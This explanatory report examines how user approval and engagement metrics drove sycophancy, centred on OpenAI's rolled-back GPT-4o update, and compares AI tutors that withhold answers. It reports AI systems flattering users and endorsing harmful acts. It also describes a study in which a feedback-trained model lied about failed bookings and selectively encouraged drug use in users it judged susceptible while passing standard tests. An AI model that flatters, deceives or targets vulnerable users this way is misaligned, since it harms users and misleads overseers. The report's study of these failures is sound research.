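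A pause also leaves the decision to the user, while a chatbot that tells people they were wrong substitutes its judgment for theirs. Asking how the sister saw it is closer to cognitive forcing, because the user still has to work out the answer.

For product testing, the most important difference between disagreement and a pop-up is that nobody can switch disagreement on and off. It is a tendency that comes from training and appears unevenly across millions of conversations, so a team can lose it without anyone proposing to remove it. The loss is also hard to notice because testers have no correct answers to grade disagreement against, while user ratings are plentiful and easy to collect.

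### How the update reached users

OpenAI explained the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in the longer one that describes its launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B test preferred the responses of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for Nick Turley's ChatGPT team.

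HH did less well in the "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. The accounts differ on how clear this warning was, which matters because a specific warning would have been harder to overrule than a vague one. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

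According to both accounts, OpenAI then went with the good test results despite the doubts of a few experts. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both versions. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which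 took about a day.

The previous version, GG, dated from late March and also had problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because that would have lost GG's improvements in math, science and coding.

### Approval in training and approval at launch

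User approval influenced HH during training, when OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including updates to memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects, so it's unknown how much the thumbs signal contributed. That signal can't be the whole explanation, because GG was sycophantic before OpenAI added it.

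The A/B test at launch also mostly measured what users liked. Training had already taught the model to do well on that measure, so the test revealed little about the model's other qualities.

Either use of approval could have caused trouble on its own. If OpenAI had left the thumbs data out of training, its candidate versions would still have differed somewhat in how much they flattered people, and a test of approval would have tended to favor the more flattering ones. If approval had played no part in the launch decision, training might still have produced HH, but the testers' doubts would have been more likely to stop its release.

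Choosing only the strongest candidates for the A/B test may have made this worse. Suppose users' approval of a version is q + s, where q is the quality of its answers and s is how much it flatters. Suppose also that its real value to users is q − 2s, and that q and s vary independently from one version to the next. The covariance between approval and real value is then

C = variance of q − 2 × variance of s

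In the formula from Chou and colleagues, the sign of C determines whether launching on a quick metric does good or harm. To use invented numbers, if q has a variance of 1 and s has a variance of 0.25, C is 0.5, and the version users like best tends to be better for them. But versions that have all passed the same quality tests will be more alike in quality. If the variance of q falls to 0.25 and the variance of s stays the same, C is −0.25, and the same A/B test tends to pick a version that is worse for users. Screening for quality is sensible, but it makes the final choice depend more on whatever the screening didn't measure.

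### Flattery in controlled experiments

HH differed from earlier versions in many ways, so its test results don't prove that users came back because of the flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) varied the flattery deliberately.

Researchers first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side. The test material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, including forging a supervisor's signature.

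The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirms people's actions 49% more often than humans do, appears to be an average of gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points on three sets of material, not a relative increase. The figure also covers only replies that explicitly took a side. A typical model took a side in about 885 of its replies to 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, so most of its replies were neither clearly for nor clearly against the user.

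Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of sycophancy. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit post where Reddit's readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or critical model over eight rounds of live chat. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales.

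| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. A team that compared the two models on ratings or on people's intention to return would choose the sycophantic one. It would miss the effect on the other person in the quarrel, who isn't a user and doesn't rate the model. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to that person. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

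A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. OpenAI's testers had been worried about HH's tone, but in this experiment the harm came from what the reply endorsed. A chatbot can apparently be friendly and still tell people they were wrong. Participants rated a reply more highly when they thought a human had written it, but it influenced them no more than a reply labeled as AI.

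The experiments compare a chatbot that endorses the user with one that disapproves. They have no neutral condition, so they don't measure how people would rate a chatbot that just asked how the sister saw it. The researchers tried neutral replies and found that people often read them as approval.

It's also unclear who was in the wrong in the live chats. In an earlier preprint of the study with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some participants were probably right and had good reason not to apologize. After a single conversation, participants reported only whether they would return. The A/B test of HH partly fills that gap, because HH's users did come back more often.

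### Ratings before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how people rated real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It focused on conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgments, or act in ways that don't reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a persecution story, declared a user's partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that the user sent word for word.

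An AI classifier rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, it found a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of borrowed moral judgments in 1 in 2,100, and of actions that conflicted with the user's values in 1 in 6,000. Users mostly asked for these answers themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and accepted them with little resistance.

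The researchers then ran the classifier on over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When the text suggested that harm had already happened, ratings were well below average if users had apparently acted on Claude's moral verdicts or sent messages it had drafted, but still above average if they had apparently adopted a false belief.

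Part of this difference comes from the method. The classifier identified regretted actions partly from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and adopted beliefs from statements like "you've opened my eyes". People who say these things will rate the conversation accordingly. The pattern is still plausible, and it matters because OpenAI first responded to the HH episode by promising to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Asking people a week later would reveal a text message they regret sending, but not a conspiracy theory they still believe.

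The higher ratings for risky conversations don't prove that people prefer being misled. Users choose which conversations to rate, and the average used for comparison is lowered by unrelated complaints, such as a programmer's thumbs-down for broken code. This is less of a concern because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area. They couldn't tell how the same person would have rated a franker reply, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues make roughly that comparison.

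Sharma and colleagues also tested how far training on approval causes the problem. Companies often train a preference model to predict which of several replies people would prefer, and use its scores as a reward signal. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out harmful answers. When a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best reply, the share of harmful picks changed little, however many replies it had to choose from.

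The preference model therefore did less damage than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't fix anything. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the thumbs data did harm by weakening a better signal. The test can't show much more, because the AI that judged the replies sometimes classified near-identical answers differently.

### An earlier warning from simulated users

Researchers had described this danger before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. In each round, the model talked with them, and training then made its highly rated replies more likely.

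The model started out well behaved, but within a few rounds it had learned to do whatever earned approval. It encouraged drug use when a user in a therapy-style conversation wanted encouragement. When a flight booking failed, it told the user the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs-down.

In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognize those users from clues in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

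An A/B test would be no better at finding this, because it averages over everyone. If all of those 2% switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, approval would rise by two percentage points, and the team would probably be pleased. In a real product, 2% of users is also a large group. After launching a later model, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate to be 560,000 people. That estimate doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the symptoms.

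Williams and colleagues found that mixing in conventional safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and start talking people out of traveling, which is harder to detect.

The simulated users were built to reward bad behavior, and the researchers concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them, but it shows that training on approval can teach a model to find such people without anyone intending it.

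### The users who complained

OpenAI withdrew the update, HH, after users posted many examples of its flattery on social media, which complicates the claim that user approval rewards flattery. One person jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI reversed course in three days and thanked everyone who had spoken up. If people dislike flattery enough to force that reversal, perhaps they can be trusted to reward honesty.

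One explanation is that the people who complained were not typical. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as its most vocal users. OpenAI hasn't published ratings from after the launch, so we don't know whether most users disliked HH or liked it as much as the test group did.

People may also have reacted differently once they saw how the model treated others. A user in an A/B test sees only the praise for their own idea, while on social media they could see ChatGPT praising everybody's, including the cereal cafe. Goldman, a journalist who used ChatGPT for feedback on her outlines, writes that being told her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer" felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. If a user gave a thumbs-up before having that doubt, it would have counted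 in HH's favor.

Both explanations suggest that public complaints are useful but catch only blatant flattery. OpenAI went back to GG, which had been in use since late March, even though Altman had called it too sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that instructing a model to stop flattering people may only teach it not to flatter them "when it'll be obvious". The booking assistant had changed in a similar way, switching from lying to discouragement.

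The people at greatest risk may not complain, since someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a hidden truth is unlikely to report the answer as a fault. In March 2025, before HH, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often such crises happen or how much of the harm ChatGPT caused.

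### New launch rules and a colder model

OpenAI announced new launch rules on May 2. It could now block a launch if experts judged that a model had problems with personality, reliability or honesty, even when the A/B test looked good. The company also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early and give direct feedback.

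These rules address the selection argument's third premise, that teams base decisions only on what the product has recorded. They still work only if someone is willing to use the veto, and OpenAI could have listened to its testers in April without any new rule. The volunteers could be valuable because keen users who share their observations seem to notice flattery better than a random sample.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks in ChatGPT than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it was working to measure long-term usefulness and not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. According to OpenAI, when someone asks a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons without deciding for them. This is deliberate friction, much like ChatGPT's study mode for students,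 and it is close to asking how the sister saw it.

In the same statement, OpenAI still treats daily, weekly and monthly return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, so someone who comes back every night to hear that their ex-partner was a monster looks like a success. (The new break reminders have two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so anyone who wants to leave has to pay a compliment first.)

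GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that month, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, gives OpenAI figures showing that the share of sycophantic replies in tests designed to provoke them fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

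So a company under heavy commercial pressure did launch a model, GPT-5, that disagreed with people more. In a second wave of complaints, opposite to the first, some users said that GPT-5 was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Altman said OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health issues and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could soon choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

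That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said the company was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The goal doesn't mean that OpenAI decided to bring flattery back. OpenAI could have reached 5% with faster answers or new features, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model can be friendly without agreeing with the user. But people in those experiments were noticeably more eager to return to a model that took their side, so a team trying to increase daily users could easily drift back toward agreement without meaning to.

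Daily use is also a doubtful sign of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more, but even then a rise in heavy use would not prove that people were doing well.

### Sycophancy in 2026

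OpenAI still describes sycophancy as unfinished work. PCWPlus reports that the company is putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict people when they are wrong, without becoming cold or hostile. It has also tried a persona instructed to treat the user as an equal and, in the words of the headline of TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals*, "feel no obligation to be subservient". Users disagree about the results. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some think the flattery is as bad as ever. The reporter's own tests suggested otherwise, but five tests by one person can't settle the question.

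Other companies have the same problem. In a 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. Users have few ways to find out that an answer on these subjects was wrong, so a thumbs-up is weak evidence that the advice was good.

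## AI tutors that withhold the answer

Unlike most people who ask a chatbot for advice about a quarrel, students who ask one for help with a math problem usually find out whether the help was any good, because they eventually take an exam without it. Researchers can therefore compare a chatbot that gives students the answer with one that makes them do the work, by measuring what the students can later do alone.

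Teachers have long added this kind of friction. A teacher who replies to a question with "What have you tried so far?" slows the student down on purpose, and students have probably always found it a little annoying.

### An exam without the chatbot

The best-known experiment comes from Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. Students practiced math problems with one of three kinds of help, then took an exam on the same topic with no help at all:

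- No AI: students had only their usual books and notes.
- Answering chatbot: a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, which would solve a problem if asked.
- Hint tutor: a version of the same chatbot, with instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

An early draft of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports results relative to the scores of students without AI, which equal 100 in the table.

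| | No AI | Answering chatbot | Hint tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 100 | 148 | 227 |
| Exam | 100 | 83 | About 100 |

Compared with students who practiced alone, students with the answering chatbot did 48% better in practice and 17% worse on the exam. The researchers think these students used the chatbot as a crutch. Students with the hint tutor did 127% better in practice but about the same on the exam.

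Students who used the hint tutor scored about a fifth higher on the exam than those who used the answering chatbot, so the tutor's friction appears effective. But they did no better than students who used books and notes, so the exam results gave a school without a chatbot no reason to buy one.

Withholding answers may not explain the whole gap between the two chatbots. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that the answering chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly, while the researchers had given the hint tutor the correct solutions. Some of the harm may have come from the answering chatbot's bad explanations.

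In surveys, the students misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those with the answering chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a research review, also warns that students can be overconfident about what they have mastered. A company that asked these students whether its chatbot had helped them learn would have found nothing alarming in their answers about either version.

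Practice scores would also have misled the company, because students with the answering chatbot outscored students without AI in practice but did worse than them on the exam. A team that compared only the two chatbots on practice scores, though, would have chosen the better one, the hint tutor. The trouble would start if students could choose between the chatbots themselves, which this experiment did not allow.

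A tutor that makes students work can also be popular. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes an experiment with fewer than 200 undergraduates in an introductory course. They learned more than twice as much, in less time, with a purpose-built AI tutor in their dorms as in their usual class, and reported feeling more engaged. But the researchers tested them right after the lesson, and compared the tutor with a class, not with a chatbot that gives answers. Harvard physics students may also be unusually willing to be questioned.

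### Khanmigo in eighteen middle schools

In those experiments, students used the tutor for a few sessions planned by researchers. Schools that buy a tutor have to hope that students will keep using it all year.

Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons and exercises, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. It designed Khanmigo to give hints and ask guiding questions because of concerns that an ordinary chatbot would do students' work for them. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

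The students were behind in math and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers picked one or two of the three grades at random. Students in those grades spent the session on Khan Academy exercises matched to their level and could open Khanmigo with one click. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other math software without a chatbot. The trial therefore compares two programs that differ in several ways, not only in the AI tutor.

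Students in the chosen grades practiced on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. They gained about 0.06 standard deviations more in math over a school year than the other grades did, enough to move a student from the middle of the ranking up two or three places in a hundred. The gain was only 0.02 in the first year, which could easily be chance, and about 0.08 in the second, when students practiced more.

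Those averages include students who had done well enough to leave the remedial sessions. The implied gain for a student who stayed in them throughout the second year is 0.14. Human tutoring adds about 0.3 on average, but intensive programs often cost several thousand dollars per student each year, compared with about $15 for the Khan Academy license.

The evidence for the overall gain is fairly good but not overwhelming. If the program had no effect, a difference as large as the main one would turn up by chance about 3% to 5% of the time, depending on how it is calculated. Oreopoulos and Low had also named the state's annual test as a main outcome, and those results are not yet available.

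The gain doesn't establish that the AI helped. A separate study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, using the same test, estimated that an hour of practice raised scores by 0.0047 standard deviations on average, and by 0.0086 in the classrooms where practice helped most. In the Tennessee trial, the gain was about 0.0072 per hour. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that "nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it".

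### How students used it

For the second year, the researchers matched the messages that 563 students sent to Khanmigo with the exercises they were doing. Although 96% of the students tried the tutor at least once, the median student wrote to it on about one practice day in three and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Across all students, about 47,000 of the 56,362 sessions with a mistake included no message to the tutor.

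Their messages fell into five groups:

| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of the tutor's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as one asking for help checking an answer | 24.2% |
| A math question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A yes or no, "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza | 9.3% |

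The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who replies only "48" may be making as little effort as possible, but Khanmigo had just asked for a number. The Twitter users who added one word to a retweet also complied minimally, though a tutor can at least follow a wrong number with another question.

### Did students leave because it withheld answers?

The web page for Oreopoulos and Low's paper on the trial includes a summary of a press column, which says that students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. The paper doesn't report this. Every student with Khanmigo had a version that withheld answers, so the trial had no comparison group whose tutor gave them. The researchers also didn't measure whether students gave up after a refusal.

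The available records fit poorly with the idea that students largely stopped using the tutor. Students still in the remedial sessions had never used it much, opening about 2.6 chats a week in the fall of 2025 and about the same number the following spring. Their weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes, so they opened slightly fewer chats per minute of practice.

Khanmigo's refusals annoyed some students. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrase, a student tells it to "just give me it" because they saw no point in redoing a problem they had already got wrong. Other students may have typed nothing because they expected a refusal. But struggling students often avoid asking anyone for help, and it is hard to ask a good question about a topic you don't understand. Angel Chung, who built a different AI tutor that sets the difficulty of practice problems, told The Hechinger Report, an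 education news site, that students "usually don't know what they don't know".

The paper's page also lists a news article that reports no learning gains and a review by Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, that highlights the 0.14 gain. The article overlooks the gains from the program as a whole. Khan's review describes those gains fairly, but it would be a mistake to credit them to the AI tutor, which he notes students rarely used.

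To know whether withholding answers was a good idea, we would need two numbers for each kind of tutor. Let u be the share of mistakes on which students use the tutor, and e the average amount they learn, or fail to learn, each time they do. The tutor's contribution is then

u × e

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tutor that withholds answers has usage u = 0.17 and an effect on learning e = 2, so its contribution is u × e = 0.34. If a tutor that gives answers has u = 0.8 and e = −1, its contribution is −0.8, and the tutor that withholds answers is much better for students. If the answer-giving tutor's e is 0.5 instead, its contribution is 0.4 and it is slightly better. The Khanmigo trial measured u for one kind of tutor and could not isolate e for either. The Turkish experiment suggests that e is negative for a chatbot that gives answers, but those students were older and their chatbot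 was often wrong.

Among students in the trial who had Khanmigo, those who chatted more improved slightly more, but the difference disappears after adjusting for how many skills each student mastered. Because students chose when to chat, the comparison is weak evidence either way on whether chatting helps.

### A tutor that speaks first

In the same school district, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a tutor that doesn't wait for a question. In March 2026, about 7,000 middle-school students spent one class period on NUMI, a practice program built for the experiment. All of them got short videos, exercises and worked solutions. The program varied two things at random:

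- The AI tutor. Half of the students had one. When they got a question wrong, it named the likely misunderstanding and took them through the solution with a question at each step. The other half simply saw the worked solution.
- The mastery rule. Half of the students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The other half could move on when they liked.

The researchers expected the two to work well together, because students who must get the next three questions right have more reason to care why they went wrong than students who can skip ahead.

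NUMI's tutor never states the final answer, but students could open the worked solution or skip the tutor's questions. The experiment therefore tests adding questions to an available solution, which is milder friction than withholding it.

The table compares students with and without the tutor when both groups had the mastery rule. The first five rows follow from the researchers' estimates for the first exercise, and the last two come from a short test about a week later.

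| | No AI | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Questions right | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Share right | 35% | 46% |
| Minutes on the exercise | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| Got three in a row right | 58% | 57% |
| Later test, same kind of question | 37% | 40% |
| Later test, question on a topic not practiced | 34% | 34% |

Students with the tutor worked more slowly and got a larger share of their questions right, although they finished with slightly fewer right answers in total. The biggest difference came after a mistake, when students with the tutor got the next attempt right 40% of the time, compared with 32% for students without it. They also needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a right answer, but took nearly three minutes longer to do so.

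Some of the tutor's advantage came from a button that offered a hint about the first step before students tried a question. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimate that the button explains most of the tutor's small advantage right after a mistake on the first question. After a mistake on the second question, an advantage of at least six points remained even under their most cautious assumptions.

The benefit a week later was small. The three-point gap rests on one test question, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in fifteen if the tutor did nothing. Most students in both groups still got the question wrong. However, practice without the tutor also added only about three points, so the tutor may have doubled what students kept from the lesson. Almost all of the advantage came from the harder topics. Without the mastery rule, tutored students did slightly worse on the later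 test than untutored students, though that could also be chance.

Philip Oreopoulos, who led both trials, told the education think tank FutureEd that the result offers "at least some hints" of value compared with no AI, an assessment that seems about right.

### What the practice records would have rewarded

NUMI's records would have been a poor guide to which design taught more. The mastery rule almost doubled the share of students without AI who got three questions in a row right, from 30% to 58%. A company could easily advertise that as twice as many students mastering the topic. But a week later, the rule by itself had made no difference to what students could do. Some had probably understood the material and forgotten it, while others had probably got their streak by guessing.

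In the same records, students with the AI tutor completed fewer questions, got fewer right in total, and were no more likely to reach a streak. A team that chose by those measures would have kept the mastery rule and dropped the tutor. Results on the later test slightly favor using both together.

Friction itself can therefore look good on the wrong measure. A rule that makes students keep practicing raises the number of questions they complete, just as the one-sentence chatbot in Chen and Gero's study raised the number of messages. Asking students what they remembered a week later would have revealed the problem, but it would have required a second class period.

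Friction also took time that students could have spent on something else. Only 56% of the students with the mastery rule reached the second exercise, compared with 78% of those without it. The tutor slowed them further, and NUMI's website was slow on the first days because so many students were using it. In a class with a fixed syllabus, a tutor that helps students with the first exercise may not be worth using if it leaves no time for the second.

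### Khan Academy's redesign

By the spring of 2026, Khan Academy's leaders had acknowledged that their tutor, Khanmigo, had been "a non-event" for most students, according to Oreopoulos and Low, who cite reporting by Chalkbeat, an education news site. Students made little use of it and often struggled to put their questions into words.

Khan Academy had already tried making the tutor easier to reach. On January 29, 2026, during the trial's second year, it set the chat window to open by itself shortly after an exercise loaded. This produced no detectable change in how often students sent a message, whether or not they had made a mistake, so the extra click had not been what kept them away.

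Khan Academy then redesigned practice so that Khanmigo activates automatically as students work, saying that students had not been seeking out its help. School districts in the trial got this version only after the trial ended, so the results can't show whether it works better.

The NUMI result gives some reason for hope, because that tutor also started the conversation. It responded to a particular mistake and asked a question the student could answer, whereas an open chat window leaves the student to think of something to say. Students who had both the tutor and the mastery rule averaged more than two of these walkthroughs in one class period.

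NUMI's tutor raised the chance of getting the next attempt right by 8.5 percentage points. If Khanmigo helped as much, but only in the 17% of mistake sessions where students messaged it, the average gain across all mistakes would be roughly 1.4 points. The trial could easily have missed an effect that small among the other differences between the two programs.

But more use may not mean more learning. In another experiment that Oreopoulos and Low describe, encouraging American elementary school children to use a reading program increased their use of it but did not improve their reading. The redesign will probably look like a success if Khan Academy judges it by the number of messages students send, because a tutor that starts more conversations will get more replies.

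The redesign doesn't fit well with the argument that weak engagement drives companies to remove friction. Letting Khanmigo give answers was the obvious way to make it more popular, but Khan Academy instead made it harder to ignore, and Oreopoulos and Low report no plan to have it answer outright. One reason may be that the school system, which cares about test scores, chose the program for the trial, set aside time for it and had teachers in the room. Students could ignore Khanmigo if they found it tiresome, but they had no way to cancel it.

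### Study mode and the other tab

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (July 29, 2025) describes a ChatGPT option that gives students hints and guiding questions "instead of quick answers" and checks their understanding through quizzes and open-ended questions. Users can leave ChatGPT whenever they like, including when it withholds an answer. Study mode ran on the ordinary model with special instructions that OpenAI had written with teachers and learning scientists. The company planned to train the behavior into its main models once it had learned what worked.

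Students had to turn on ChatGPT's study mode by choosing "Study and learn" from a menu, and could turn it off in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI presents this as flexibility, and for many purposes it is, since someone who only needs the date of a treaty shouldn't have to answer questions about it first.

The option to turn study mode off is also a weakness, because students are most tempted to do so when they are stuck, which is when its questions might help most. Most will never turn it on if they behave like Meta's users, few of whom used the setting to hide like counts unless it was already on. But having study mode on by default would annoy most ChatGPT users, since they aren't studying.

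The announcement quotes college students who liked study mode, including one who finally understood a difficult idea after a three-hour session. It gives no test results and no figures for how many people used the option in early testing. OpenAI promised to publish a deeper analysis after longer studies of how students learn.

According to reports from the spring of 2026, study mode had disappeared from ChatGPT's menu, although people could still start it by typing a command. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since restored it. OpenAI has published no reason for the change. Study mode may have done badly on retention, which would matter to OpenAI because it counts return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but companies rearrange their menus for many reasons. Fewer students will come across study mode if they have to know about it already.

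Building friction into a tutor doesn't stop students from getting answers elsewhere. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on ALEKS, an online math program. Over nearly three years, the way students worked changed steadily, but only on problems that are easy to hand to an AI, and the change disappeared when someone supervised them. The researchers couldn't see what else was on the students' screens, so they can't be certain AI was responsible, though it is hard to think of another explanation.

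If that is what happened, a tutor that withholds answers is competing with every chatbot that gives them, and students working at home can switch in a second. The Khanmigo and NUMI trials both took place in class, so they don't show how many students would switch. Records of finished problems in a program like ALEKS don't show this either. A student who copies the answer from another window finishes sooner, and a team that measured how quickly students got through their work would count that as an improvement.

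## Proposals to measure outcomes instead of approval

Unlike AI tutors, most AI products have no exam to show whether they helped. A team that wants to know whether an extra step improves people's decisions can look for a quick measure that reliably stands in for good decisions, or check the decisions of at least some users, though both are harder than counting thumbs-up ratings.

### When a quick measure can stand in for an outcome

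A surrogate metric is safe only if it captures the whole effect of a change on the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice turned this idea into a formal test in 1989, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) states it in one line:

T ⊥ Y | S

Here T is the treatment, such as a new version of a chatbot, S is the surrogate, such as a thumbs-up, and Y is the outcome, such as whether the user made a good decision. The line means that once we know S, also knowing T doesn't help us predict Y. Among people who pressed thumbs-up, users of the new version should have made good decisions as often as users of the old one, and the same should hold among people who pressed thumbs-down.

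Effective friction fails this test because it works by two routes. It annoys people, which lowers ratings, and it makes them check the answer, which improves decisions whether or not ratings rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a company's past tests every extra point on the thumbs-up rate came with half a point more good decisions. A new step then lowers the thumbs-up rate by two points but raises the share of good decisions by three:

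effect predicted from ratings = 0.5 × (−2) = −1 point

actual effect = +3 points

The team would conclude that the step does harm.

One response is to combine many short-term measures into a single prediction of the long-term outcome, which the economist Susan Athey and three co-authors call a surrogate index. A team uses historical data to learn how the short-term measures predict the outcome, then applies that relationship to a new test. Athey and colleagues tried the index on a job-training program in California, where employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that including more short-term measures makes it more plausible that the whole effect on the long-term outcome passes through them.

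*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing hidden decides both who gets the new version and how well they do. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: the short-term measures together pass Prentice's test.
- Comparability: the short-term measures predict the outcome in the new test just as they did in the historical data.

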